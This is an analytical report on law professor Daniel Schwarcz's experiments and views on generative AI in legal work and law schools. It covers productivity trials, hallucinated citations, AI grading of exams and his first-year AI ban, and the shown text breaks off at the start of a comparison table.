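# Daniel Schwarcz on generative AI in legal education and legal practice

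## Who Daniel Schwarcz is and what his experiments measured

Daniel Schwarcz is a law professor at the University of Minnesota who studies insurance law and the use of generative AI in legal work. Generative AI ("AI" for short) is software that writes text in response to a request, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Since 2023 Schwarcz and his co-authors have run some of the first experiments on how people do legal work with it. He has used the results to advise law schools and law firms in interviews, podcasts and an op-ed.

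Schwarcz came to AI through insurance. After Amherst College, Harvard Law School and a clerkship, he joined the firm Ropes & Gray, where his main client was Lloyd's of London. He noticed how much insurance mattered in practice and how few legal academics wrote about it. Insurers depend on predicting losses and fraud, so they took an early interest in machine learning, and from about 2011 Schwarcz asked how the rules on discrimination should apply to their methods. He told the ABA Journal (2026), in a podcast of February 18, that the first public version of ChatGPT astonished him. His colleague Jonathan Choi was then looking for co-authors to test it on law school exams, and Schwarcz joined. Most of his research since then has been about AI.

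In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast episode of May 12, 2026, Schwarcz said that he bans AI for his first-year students and gives them exams without access to it. He would teach its use in the second and third years. He wants law firms to adopt AI now and check its output. He worries most that people who rely on AI will never develop legal judgment of their own. He is much less worried about hallucinations, which are false content that an AI presents as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. His experiments mostly bear on his advice to firms, and he acknowledges that he has no data on the first-year ban.

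### Why he distrusts exam scores

Researchers usually measure an AI model with a benchmark, giving it an exam and counting the right answers. Schwarcz grants that benchmarks are easy to run and useful for tracking improvement, but he objects that a lawyer cannot tell from the score whether the model will help. Lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of their work, so they have to check AI output. If checking takes longer than doing the job unaided, even a model that passes the bar exam slows the lawyer down. The lawyer may also be bad at working with the model. In his 2026 op-ed in Insurance Thought Leadership, *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, he called exams "the wrong benchmark" and asked instead whether lawyers with AI outperform comparable lawyers without it.

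In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign people by chance to use AI or not, so they can attribute differences in the results to the AI.

Schwarcz's first AI study, though, was a benchmark. In *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023) gave the December 2022 version of ChatGPT the final exams of four Minnesota courses, which had 95 multiple-choice questions and 12 essay questions in total. One author generated the answers from standard prompts and mixed them in with the students' papers. The others graded the essays without knowing which were ChatGPT's. ChatGPT passed every course with an average of C+, but ranked at or near the bottom of each class: 36th of 40 in constitutional law, 18th of 19 in employee benefits, 66th of 67 in taxation and last of 75 in torts. It stated legal rules well and beat the class average on a few questions. It was poor at finding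 the legal issues in a set of facts and applying the rules to them, which is most of what law exams test. In one constitutional law essay, it clearly identified only one of five issues. It did no better than guessing on tax questions that needed mathematics.

Those grades are now outdated. By February 2026, Schwarcz's interviewer at the ABA Journal assumed that AI could graduate at the top of its class.

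The next study, Choi and Schwarcz's *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (2023), gave the AI to students and compared their exam results with and without GPT-4, the best-performing model at the time. According to JD Journal's *AI Boosts Performance for Low-Achieving Law Students, But Hinders Top Performers* (2023), the sample was only 48 students, who first worked unaided, then were trained to write prompts, then worked with GPT-4. The model helped a good deal on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. The weakest students gained about 45 percentile points (places in a class of a hundred) and the best lost about 20. This is the leveling effect, in which AI helps weak performers most and helps strong ones little or harms their work.

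Some of that pattern would probably have appeared without any AI. Students who score unusually low or high on one exam tend to score closer to the average on the next, because the same luck is unlikely to repeat. Schwarcz and his co-authors later cited this study as an example of research with imperfectly matched comparison groups.

Choi and Schwarcz also graded exams that GPT-4 wrote alone. With basic prompts, it performed like a mediocre student. With the best prompts, it scored higher than both the average student working alone and the average student using GPT-4. This complicates the argument about benchmarks, because if AI alone does better than a person with AI, comparing people with and without it leaves out the best performer. Schwarcz replied in February 2026 that technical, practical and regulatory obstacles put fully autonomous legal work a long way off. Neither of the two trials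 that followed the exam study had an AI-only group.

### Faster work of about the same quality

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz next replaced exams with the kind of work a firm gives a junior associate, a salaried lawyer in the first years of practice. In the summer of 2023 they enrolled 60 Minnesota students and new graduates, replaced 22 who dropped out, and ended with 59. Each participant watched about two hours of training videos and then did four tasks: a complaint for federal court, a contract between a homeowner and a housepainter, a section of an employee handbook on breaks for pumping breast milk, and a memo advising a client about an allergen warning. Half had access to GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other half had it for the handbook section and the memo. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz graded the work blind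 on a 4.0 scale, and the participants tracked their own time.

| Task | Average grade without GPT-4 | Average grade with GPT-4 | Average minutes without | Average minutes with | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 161 | 122 | 24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 70 | 48 | 32% |
| Employee handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | 37 | 29 | 21% |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | 244 | 216 | 12% |

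The time savings were statistically significant on all four tasks. The only statistically significant change in grades was the increase on the contract, about two-thirds of the difference between a B and a B+. Without having seen their grades, the participants ranked the tasks by how helpful GPT-4 was, and their ranking matched the order of the grade changes.

The leveling effect appeared again on the complaint and the contract. This time the authors used a more careful test, measuring how strongly a participant's grade on one task predicted the same person's grade on another. Among people who wrote the complaint unaided, a lead of one grade point on another task went with a lead of 0.66 points on the complaint. Among people who had GPT-4 for the complaint, it went with a lead of only 0.16 points. For the contract, the figures were 0.56 and 0.19. Time savings, by contrast, were about equal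 for slow and fast workers.

The test assumes, as the authors state, that each task predicts the others equally well, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. The people who had GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract did only the handbook and the memo unaided, so those two tasks had to measure their skill. Yet the two hardly predicted each other even without AI (0.01 in one direction, 0.29 in the other). A weak measure of skill would flatten the line even if GPT-4 had no leveling effect. The evidence for leveling in this trial is therefore weaker than the evidence for time savings.

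Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz call their results "almost certainly" a lower bound on what AI can do for legal efficiency, because the models were improving, specialized legal tools were arriving and their participants had only a few hours' training. The 2023 software did reject any text longer than two or three pages, and several participants complained that this slowed them down. But other features of the trial may have made the gains look larger than they would be in practice. The participants had volunteered for a study of AI, and they received a flat $300, which rewarded finishing early, whereas lawyers who bill by the hour earn more by taking longer. The authors concede this but answer that competition and client pressure also hold down lawyers' hours.

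### Better work with newer tools

In October 2024 Schwarcz and a larger team repeated the exercise with two newer kinds of AI (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Powered Lawyering*). One was o1-preview, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. The other was Vincent AI, a legal assistant from the company vLex that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), meaning it first looks up documents and then bases its answer on them.

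The team planned for 153 participants and reported on 127, all upper-level or master's students at Minnesota and the University of Michigan. Each did six tasks. The trial's public registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024), describes a rotation in which every student did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two with no AI. Law professors scored each piece of work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism, and overall quality was the average of the five scores. The team filed the registration on December 20, 2024, more than six weeks after the tasks ended, so it is not evidence that they chose these measures before they had the data.

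This time both quality and speed improved. LawSites reported the figures from the March 2025 working paper. On four of the six tasks, o1-preview raised overall quality by about 10 to 28 percent and Vincent AI by 8 to 15 percent. Both tools reduced the time spent on five tasks, o1-preview by 12 to 28 percent and Vincent AI by 14 to 37 percent. Legal analysis improved on three tasks with o1-preview, which had not happened with GPT-4. Vincent AI's advantage was fewer hallucinations in its users' work.

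The gains were mostly in clarity, organization and professionalism. These are three of the five scores averaged to measure quality, so the measure leans toward presentation, where AI is strong. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. The one clear improvement in accuracy came with o1-preview, on a task that required students to analyze a single document they were given.

Neither tool improved students' work on the one transactional task, drafting a non-disclosure agreement (a contract to keep information secret). Schwarcz guessed to the ABA Journal that students may not have known what to ask the AI for, since law students do not learn to draft such agreements. He also guessed that filling in the model form they were given may have worked well enough by hand. The earlier trial favors the second guess, because GPT-4 helped most there with a painting contract that students had to write themselves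 from given terms. Each trial had only one transactional task, so it is too early to say that AI is weak at transactional work in general.

The leveling effect also faded with o1-preview and Vincent AI. In May 2026 Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association that these tools had helped everyone, "including our high performers," and he thought the better models were part of the reason. But a trial on legal reasoning that he and other colleagues ran in the fall of 2025 again found that strong writers did worse when they used AI to revise. In 2023 he had claimed that AI might narrow the gap between elite and other lawyers. If newer tools help strong lawyers too, that prediction loses much of its support.

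The law firms Fredrikson & Byron and Robins Kaplan funded the 2024 trial together with the two law schools. Schwarcz's chair at Minnesota is named after Fredrikson & Byron. OpenAI and vLex gave the participants free access to their tools but did not fund the project.

### What the productivity figures mean

Published accounts give three different ranges for the gain in productivity. Gelfand's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?*, in the law school's spring 2025 magazine, gives 34 to 140 percent. Schwarcz's early 2026 op-ed gives 50 to 130 percent in five of six tasks. In February 2026, he told the ABA Journal that the gain was 30 to 60 percent on average.

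The first two figures come from successive versions of the same paper. An early abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reported gains of 38 to 115 percent for Vincent AI and 34 to 140 percent for o1-preview, and the magazine combined these into a single range of 34 to 140 percent. A revised abstract later in 2025 reported gains of 50 to 130 percent in five of six tasks. The 2026 journal version keeps that figure, so it is the one to use, along with the qualification that it covers five of the six tasks. The 30 to 60 percent figure comes from a spoken summary of his research as a whole, which includes the weaker results with GPT-4.

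The registration defines productivity as the overall quality score divided by the minutes that the student reported spending, so none of these numbers means that a lawyer gets through twice as many cases. If quality rises by 20 percent and time falls by 25 percent, productivity rises by 60 percent (1.20 ÷ 0.75 = 1.60). The ratio can also favor faster work of lower quality. Work that scores 4 after half an hour counts as more productive than work that scores 6 after an hour, though a client in a lawsuit may well prefer the work that scored 6.

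The largest gains also look bigger than the average scores and times would suggest. In the working paper, o1-preview's best improvement in quality and its best saving in time were both 28 percent. Even if both came from the same task, the combined productivity gain would be 78 percent, well short of the reported 140 percent. The authors probably calculated the ratio of quality to time for each student and then averaged the ratios, which gives great weight to a few people who finish very fast. The average grades and times in the GPT-4 trial yield gains of about 58 percent on the contract, 39 percent on the complaint, 29 percent on the handbook and 11 percent on the memo. The comparison is rough because the scales differ, but the newer tools' advance over GPT-4 in productivity was probably smaller than the headline range implies, and their advance in quality is better supported.

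### Students in place of lawyers, and models out of date

Schwarcz concedes that all of these trials are limited because the participants were students and attended selective schools. He considers them good proxies for first- or second-year associates, since firms already give students real work in summer jobs, but he does not know how far the results apply to experienced lawyers. He expects experienced lawyers to gain more because they are better at judging the quality of work, though the GPT-4 studies, in which the strongest students gained least, would suggest the opposite. He has not been able to test this because he lacks the money for a trial, which would need about a hundred lawyers for three hours each. He also cannot easily study firms from the outside. He told the ABA Journal that they will talk in general terms but lose interest when he asks for their data.

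The other limit is how quickly the technology changes. "You're always testing outdated technology," he said in the same interview. When the journal version of the o1-preview trial came out in 2026, the students had done their tasks more than a year earlier, with a preview release of one of the first reasoning models. In May 2026 he said of such results, "Our answers give us baselines, but they don't tell us where we are."

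## Fabricated sources, overreliance and the loss of legal judgment

Schwarcz thinks lawyers worry too much about hallucinated citations. In February 2026 he told the ABA Journal that they were "almost an overblown risk," because a lawyer can prevent them by checking that every cited source exists. He called the actual risk to most practicing lawyers "pretty negligible." In his view, invented cases make headlines because they are so strange, but lawyers have always done something similar by citing real cases for points those cases do not support, which is harder to spot.

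### Fabricated cases

Schwarcz's own data on hallucinations come from the 2024 trial of o1-preview and Vincent AI. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release, quotes the working paper's counts of 11 hallucinations in work done with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent AI and 4 with no AI. vLex advertised this as fewer hallucinations than humans produce, but with roughly 250 pieces of work in each group, a difference of one means nothing. Even the gap between 11 and 4 could be luck. If 15 hallucinations were randomly divided between two groups of equal size, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) concluded that only Vincent AI, the RAG tool, raised productivity without raising error rates, but these counts are too small to support that conclusion.

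The counts also describe finished work, after the students had a chance to catch errors, and the tools' raw answers are worse. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools with RAG hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent, so lawyers who use such tools still have to check the answers.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where AI produced fake citations or other false content. When Schwarcz spoke in February 2026, the trend seemed to contradict him. In late December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at an estimated 712 decisions worldwide, about 90 percent of them from that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported a total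 of 2,334 by November 23, 2026. But the quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and he has concluded that hallucinations are not a major problem.

Some of that decline may only reflect delay in finding cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. That is over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025, so Charlotin evidently keeps finding older cases, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

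Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The United States alone has over a million lawyers, and most legal professionals now use AI at work, so 800 cases since 2023 is not many. The true number is higher because the database includes only cases that a court noticed and wrote about.

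Schwarcz is probably right that the risk is small for a lawyer who checks, but he said himself in May 2026 that many people do not check. Pfefferkorn observed in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers kept filing invented cases despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

His comparison with mischaracterized cases is also less reassuring than it sounds. Anyone can check whether a case exists with a free lookup tool, but checking whether it supports the argument takes careful reading, which uses up some of the time that AI saves. Hicks also cites research by the legal AI company Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes made errors that a citation lookup would not catch, such as conceding points needlessly, dropping strong arguments or relying on decisions that courts had set aside.

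Schwarcz, an insurance scholar, expects malpractice policies to cover lawsuits over AI errors, perhaps at slightly higher premiums. He knew of no malpractice policy that excluded them, though he advised lawyers to check their own. He sees no new kind of risk, because some lawyers have always failed to check sources or been careless with confidential information. It is also often hard to establish what part AI played in a mistake. However, liability insurance may well not cover court fines or damage to a lawyer's reputation, and he doubts that a market for such cover will develop. These are common consequences of citing an invented case, so the lawyer bears much of the harm, which can be serious. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* lists a lawyer in Colorado who was temporarily suspended, and a federal prosecutor in North Carolina who resigned after a 30-year career, having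 reportedly used AI to catch up on a filing.

### Answers that lawyers do not understand

When Schwarcz spoke to the American Arbitration Association in May 2026, he ranked damage to lawyers' judgment as the highest risk. He had made the argument in early 2025, in an interview reprinted as Xira's *Empirical Evidence On The Impact Of AI In Law* (2025). "Writing is thinking," he said. Drafting a memo from scratch requires deciding what the issues are and how they fit together, but someone who starts from an AI draft can skip that work and may never look beyond what the draft contains, which Schwarcz called "falling asleep at the wheel."

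That May, in *Thinking Like A Lawyer In The Age Of Generative AI*, Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2025) asked why legal practice had changed so little when AI could already do so much. The usual answers are that professions adopt technology slowly and that institutions get in the way. They added that lawyers have trouble deeply understanding AI's answers to complex or unfamiliar problems. They wrote that this had "nothing to do with" hallucinated sources. Even if every citation in an AI memo is correct, the lawyer may be unable to tell whether the analysis is good, discuss it with a judge or client, adapt it to new facts or connect it with other issues. They thought the difficulty might fade as the profession adapts, or might be a lasting feature of legal reasoning, especially for junior lawyers.

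### A trial that took the AI away

In the fall of 2025, Schwarcz tested part of this with three Minnesota colleagues, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, published in April 2026, reports the results. About 100 second- and third-year students played law firm associates working on an unfamiliar subject, servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that stay with an object when it changes hands. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI at the start. The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time.

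| Task | Time limit | Early AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo stating the legal rule, based on five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions, closed-book | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a second memo applying the rule to new facts, with the first memo at hand | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini | Gemini |

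Students in the early AI group were also told to upload the sources to Gemini and ask for a synthesis of the rule, then read the sources themselves, check the answer against them and ask follow-up questions. Schwarcz wanted to imitate careful use of a commercial legal research tool. The results are therefore weak evidence about students who paste in an assignment and submit whatever comes back.

The professors had registered in advance their hypothesis that the early AI users would write better first memos but do worse once they lost the AI, because they would not have absorbed the law.

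As predicted, the early AI users did better on the first memo. Their memos were 50 to 70 percent better, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, and they finished in about 61 minutes on average, compared with about 70 for the control group. Contrary to the prediction, they did no worse on the multiple-choice questions, and they wrote better second memos than the control group even though nobody had AI for that task. Schwarcz told Law360 that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer" (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*). The researchers had designed the trial to detect harm, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

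### Better understanding or better notes

In the Steno podcast *Questioning Everything We Think We Know About AI in Law*, Schwarcz's explanation is that the AI users "understood the law better" and kept that understanding when they no longer had the AI. His evidence is that their advantage on the second memo disappears when the analysis controls for the score on the first, meaning that they did no better than other students whose first memos were equally good.

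A simpler explanation is that the students had their own first memos in front of them while they wrote the second. The early AI users had much better first memos, so they could copy a better statement of the rule whether or not they understood it better.

Controlling for the first score cannot show whether the advantage came from the student's understanding or the quality of the notes, because the score reflects both. Under either explanation, students with equally good first memos should write equally good second memos. Controlling for the score also means the comparison is no longer random. Although students were randomly assigned to use AI, one who earned a given score unaided was probably more able than one who earned it with Gemini's help, so the analysis compares different kinds of students.

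The multiple-choice test is better evidence of understanding, because students took it without AI or the sources. If the AI users had understood the law better, they should have scored higher. The authors report only that early AI use did not reduce comprehension, but six questions could easily miss a modest difference. In a clearer trial, students would hand in their first memos before starting the second task, or some of the control group would receive a memo that another student had written with AI.

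Better notes help a lawyer working at a desk. But in May 2026 Schwarcz suggested that AI could also make junior associates better in oral arguments, client meetings and discussions with partners, where they often have to answer without notes. Those situations are closer to the closed-book test, so the trial gives his suggestion little support.

In the comments on *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, a reader objected that the control group could not properly absorb the sources and write a memo in 75 minutes without AI. Schwarcz replied that the sources came to 12 pages and fewer than 5,000 words, that the memo only needed to be about 750 words, and that the authors had tested the time limit beforehand. The students had financial incentives to do well, and he took the control group's average time of 69.46 minutes as a sign that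 they had enough time.

It could equally mean that many of them ran out of time. The limit was 75 minutes, so an average close to 70 suggests that many students worked until the end or nearly so. Schwarcz acknowledged that the authors could not tell how long students spent reading and how long writing, and that some would have done better with more time. He added that lawyers often work under tight limits too. That is a fair defense, but the trial then shows what AI does for people in a hurry, and the advantage might shrink if the control group could read without time pressure.

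Schwarcz thought the trial's neat division of the work was the bigger artificial element. A partner who wants a memo does not usually supply the sources, set the research as a separate task and explain how to use AI. He accepted that this structure may be one reason AI helped. Another reader pointed out that the tasks all involved finding or applying a given legal rule. The trial did not test whether AI helps a lawyer work out what the question is, which is necessary when advising a client in an emotionally and strategically complicated dispute.

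### When AI made good memos worse

The last task also surprised the authors, who had expected AI to improve all the second memos, especially the weaker ones. The weaker memos did improve, but the stronger ones often got slightly worse.

Schwarcz suspects that fatigue was the cause. The students had been working for almost three hours and had 20 minutes left. He thinks that those with good drafts accepted changes that made precise wording vaguer or added repetition, and didn't notice the damage because they already knew what they had meant to say. He told the American Arbitration Association that this was speculation, though it matched his own experience with AI.

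The trial does not show that AI caused the decline, because no group revised without it. As in the 2023 exam study, scores that owed something to luck would drift back toward the average the second time, which would produce some of the pattern. Tired students might also have made good drafts worse without AI. The finding is a good reason to run another trial with an unaided group, but it is weaker evidence of overreliance than the authors' advice suggests.

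### Whether the essay survives the trial

On May 13, 2026, about five weeks after the trial came out, a journal published the essay on cognitive limits, *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI*, online. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues still say in its summary that lawyers often struggle to understand AI's answers to complex or unfamiliar problems, and that this is "especially acute for junior lawyers." But the students in the trial were near-beginners working on unfamiliar law, and AI seemed to help them.

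The essay and the trial can be reconciled only if the essay's claim is narrower than it sounds. The students had 12 pages of sources, were told to read them, and had to extract a single rule. An associate who asks AI about a large dispute may get an answer based on dozens of cases, with no time to read them all. The essay's claim may well hold for that associate. For a small problem with the sources at hand, the trial suggests that inexperienced people can use an AI answer well enough to build on it. If Schwarcz is right about why the good memos got worse, the revision task supports the essay, because those students didn't see that the AI had harmed their own work.

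### Advice for lawyers, and the long term

In a National Law Review article quoted in the University of Minnesota Law School's announcement (2026), the four professors offered advice based on the trial. They recommended that lawyers and students use AI mainly where they can assess, explain and build on the output themselves, give it narrow, well-defined parts of a project instead of whole assignments, and not rely on it when exhausted or under severe time pressure. Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association that working in small pieces lets lawyers keep their own mental map of the problem. He also advised lawyers always to check the output and to keep asking whether AI had really helped.

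This is sensible advice, but the trial did not test most of it. The trial never compared small tasks with whole assignments, or rested students with tired ones. The advice to use AI where one can judge the output also fits awkwardly with the main result, since the students gained from AI on a subject that was new to them. They could check its answer only because they had the sources and time to read them.

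The advice about time pressure will be the hardest to follow. Schwarcz defended the 75-minute limit by arguing that lawyers often have to work fast. People who are short of time are also the most tempted to let AI do the work. The North Carolina prosecutor, for example, was reportedly trying to catch up.

None of this shows how years of AI use will affect a lawyer. Schwarcz says he mainly teaches students how to learn law, since they will forget most of the law itself, and he worries that too much AI, or the wrong use of it, will keep them from developing that skill. He told the American Arbitration Association that there are still no data on this. Cline (2026) argues in *Who learns to think like a lawyer* that AI-assisted work disrupts three ways lawyers become experts: drafting, research that leads from one source to another, and learning how confident to be when the answer is uncertain.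 A student could do well in a three-hour trial and still lose all three over a career. Researchers would have to follow lawyers with and without AI for years to find out, and it will become harder to find lawyers for the group without it as AI spreads through law firms.

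## Teaching AI in law school and keeping it out of first-year exams

Schwarcz keeps AI away from beginners because there is no data on how years of using it affect a lawyer. In February 2026 he told the ABA Journal that first-year students should not use AI at all. In May he told the American Arbitration Association that he was "still a traditionalist" about them. His first-year exams are closed-book, and he makes sure students physically cannot access AI while they write.

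Schwarcz thinks older students should learn AI mostly through practice. He says an hour or two of tips is useful, but AI has no clear rules of use, and people get good results from it in different ways, much as senior lawyers use their associates differently. In his training sessions for law firms and in-house legal departments, he gives a short talk and then sets a legal problem. The group tries it without AI, then with AI, and reflects on the difference.

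He is less sure when the change should come. In February he could not say whether the second or third year was the right time. In May he said training should start "once you get to the second and third year."

### The argument for a first-year ban

AI-free exams are the easier part to defend. In a reply printed in Leiter Reports' *AI grades law school exams about as well as human law professors* (2025), Schwarcz argues that a law exam is meant to show a student's own legal reasoning, and that AI help undermines this. The argument assumes only that AI can now write a good exam answer, so it doesn't depend on a theory of how students learn.

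The argument for keeping AI out of first-year study has three premises: using AI well requires a lawyer's skills, students have to build those skills before they use AI, and no data yet show that students can develop them while using AI.

Schwarcz thinks the skills lawyers learn for courtrooms and depositions also get the best out of AI. These include asking follow-up questions, posing hypotheticals, noticing ambiguous language, raising counterarguments, arguing in the alternative and being precise. Someone who lacks them can make terrible mistakes with AI and never notice. This is plausible, though his early trials offer little support, since the weakest students gained most from GPT-4. But those trials graded finished work, and a weak student may hand in a better memo without being able to tell when the AI is wrong.

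Schwarcz is "pretty confident," though he has no data, that students must build these skills without AI. His 2026 trial on legal reasoning can't show whether he is right, because its participants had already finished their first year. In a February interview, he said the early results had made him somewhat less inclined to discourage AI, and that it might even strengthen reasoning by making the rules clearer, but he still defended the first-year ban.

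The ban rests on a judgment about which mistake would be worse, because missing data are not evidence of harm. Students who avoid AI for a year can probably catch up, especially if learning to use it mostly takes a short talk and some practice, but students who never learned to reason through a problem may not know what they are missing. This is a decent argument for caution, provided that a year without AI does students little harm.

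### Feedback on practice exams

Schwarcz wants AI in first-year teaching, as long as the professor is the one using it. His interest goes back to *The Impact of Individualized Feedback on Law Student Performance* (Schwarcz and Farganis, 2017). *The Impact of Individualized Feedback* studied first-year students who were randomly assigned to sections that took their classes together. Only some sections had a professor who gave individual feedback, and two sections sometimes shared a larger class, which allowed a comparison of their grades. Students from the feedback sections consistently did better. According to the abstract quoted by Above the Law, the gain approached "1/3 of a grade increment" after controls for admission test scores, college grades, gender, race and country of birth, and it seemed larger for weaker students.

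Michael Simkovic, another law professor, wondered whether the professors who gave feedback were simply better teachers. The study can't rule that out, because students were randomly assigned to sections but professors were not randomly assigned to give feedback. He also asked whether the students had learned law or only how to take law exams. Schwarcz thinks feedback teaches both exam writing and legal reasoning, but it is impossible to distinguish the two from grades alone.

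Giving this feedback takes him about a week a year. Each first-year student gets a midterm grade, a completed rubric (a list of the points a good answer should make, with a score for each) and several paragraphs of comments. He has had little luck persuading colleagues to do the same. After ChatGPT came out, he kept testing new models on this task, but the results became really good only recently.

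Schwarcz then joined Kevin Cope, Jens Frankenreiter, Scott Hirst, Eric Posner and Dane Thorley to test AI grading in *Grading Machines* (2026). They used old civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations exams from law schools ranked in the top 30. *GradeLegal* (2026), a later paper on German exams, reports that the earlier study used 205 student submissions and GPT-5. The researchers gave the model the exam question, a student's answer and the grading rubric, and asked it to fill in the rubric. Its scores had a correlation of up to 0.93 with the professor's when it had a detailed rubric, and up to 0.80 when it had no explicit guidance.

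A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, though the scores themselves can differ. An AI that marked every exam ten points too low would still reach 1. That matters little on a curve, where only the order counts, but even a correlation of 0.93 allows the order to change. If scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the students whom the professor placed exactly in the middle of the class would land below the 36th percentile or above the 64th under AI grading. At 0.80, those limits widen to the 27th and 73rd. The best result was 0.93, and Schwarcz put the usual range at 0.80 to 0.90.

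The comparison also uses only one professor's grades. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was only 0.58, where 1 would be perfect. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, Posner says that "there isn't an objective grade," and that a more structured rubric brings the AI closer to a particular professor's approach. An AI that follows the rubric may overlook a good argument that the professor did not foresee. Nagl found that no one had tested automatic graders on defensible answers of this kind.

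For feedback, the AI's accuracy on each line of the rubric matters more than its accuracy on the total score, because a student needs to know which issue they missed or which rule they misstated. Schwarcz wants to test line-by-line accuracy next. Written comments will be harder to test, because two excellent sets of comments on the same exam may have little in common. The 2017 gains came from professors' feedback, and the grading study did not track whether students improved, so neither study shows that AI feedback raises grades. Schwarcz went further than his evidence in December 2025, when he suggested that law schools might meet a new American Bar Association requirement for first-year feedback "simply by relying on AI grading of exams."

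It also makes the first-year ban harder to define. Schwarcz admits that it is hard to tell students he will use AI to give them feedback but they may not use it themselves. In that December reply he also said that law students themselves should use AI for feedback, and a first-year student who does this by uploading a practice answer and a rubric to ChatGPT is using AI. A rule that students must write first and consult AI afterward would fit his reasons better than a rule against using it "at all."

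### Grading, disclosure and consent

Schwarcz would not let AI assign the grades that count. In Artificial Lawyer's *AI Can Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors* (2025), he said this was because nobody yet knew whether AI was as reliable as a human grader. In his reply to Leiter Reports that month, he said grading was simply meant to produce reliable, consistent evaluations, so he saw much less of a problem with AI grading if it could do that well.

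By May 27, 2026, in the ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence can be used for grading law school exams*, he had added an objection that applies even to a perfect AI grader. Students expect a human to grade them, and he thinks it unfair to change that without their agreement. He would have professors grade the exams themselves first, then run them through an AI and recheck any grades that differ. He thinks they should disclose this, just as many universities make students disclose their own AI use. In February he had also advised removing names before uploading an exam and probably getting the student's consent. He points out that professors hold power over their students. That power also makes consent less meaningful, since few students will refuse someone who is about to grade them.

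Unlike Schwarcz, Jack Graves, a law professor at Syracuse, lets ChatGPT grade first and then spot-checks the results. He is certain that it scores essays more consistently than he does, and he has found one outright hallucination in more than 1,000 interactions. But Nagl cites research showing that graders who have already seen a grade move their own toward it, so a professor who looks at the AI's score first is less likely to catch its mistakes. This is a reason besides fairness to use Schwarcz's order.

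A reader of Leiter Reports objected that professors who stop grading no longer see what their students understood. Graves can partly address this by asking the AI which ten issues gave the class the most trouble.

Daniel Linna, who directs law and technology initiatives at Northwestern's law school, disagrees with Schwarcz about disclosure. He told the ABA Journal that schools need to "get past this idea" of prohibiting and disclosing, because more and more of the tools people use include AI. He does not grade with AI himself. His point is good for ordinary writing software, where a notice about AI would soon mean nothing. It is less convincing for exams, because a professor knows whether an AI scored them, and that matters a lot to students.

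### AI as a tutor for beginners

A Stanford study makes it less clear that students lose little by spending a year without AI. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen professors who teach first-year contracts from the same casebook wrote questions of the kind students bring to office hours. The researchers chose 40 of them. Each professor answered ten written by others, and two Google tools answered all 40: Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in Schwarcz's reasoning trial, and NotebookLM, which could draw on the casebook. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of answers, without knowing who or what had written them, and each time chose the answer they would rather give a student.

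The professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75 percent of the time. They flagged 3.5 percent of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12 percent of the professors' answers. The professors had written their answers quickly, with a target of three minutes and instructions not to do research. But students also get quick answers in office hours, and they have no professor to ask when they work late at night.

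These results weaken Schwarcz's warning that beginners will make mistakes with AI that they cannot see, at least for short questions about contract law. They do not address his worry about skills, because the study measured which answers professors liked, not whether students learned from them. It also did not cover longer tutoring conversations. Answers with more questions and step-by-step guidance tended to win less often, and a tutor that gives excellent finished answers could let students skip the thinking. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, says in Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* that how best to use such tools for learning is still an open question, and that the team is not calling for wholesale adoption.

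### Berkeley, Chicago and the case against default bans

Two leading law schools announced new rules in 2026, and both differ from Schwarcz's approach.

| | Schwarcz | Berkeley | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
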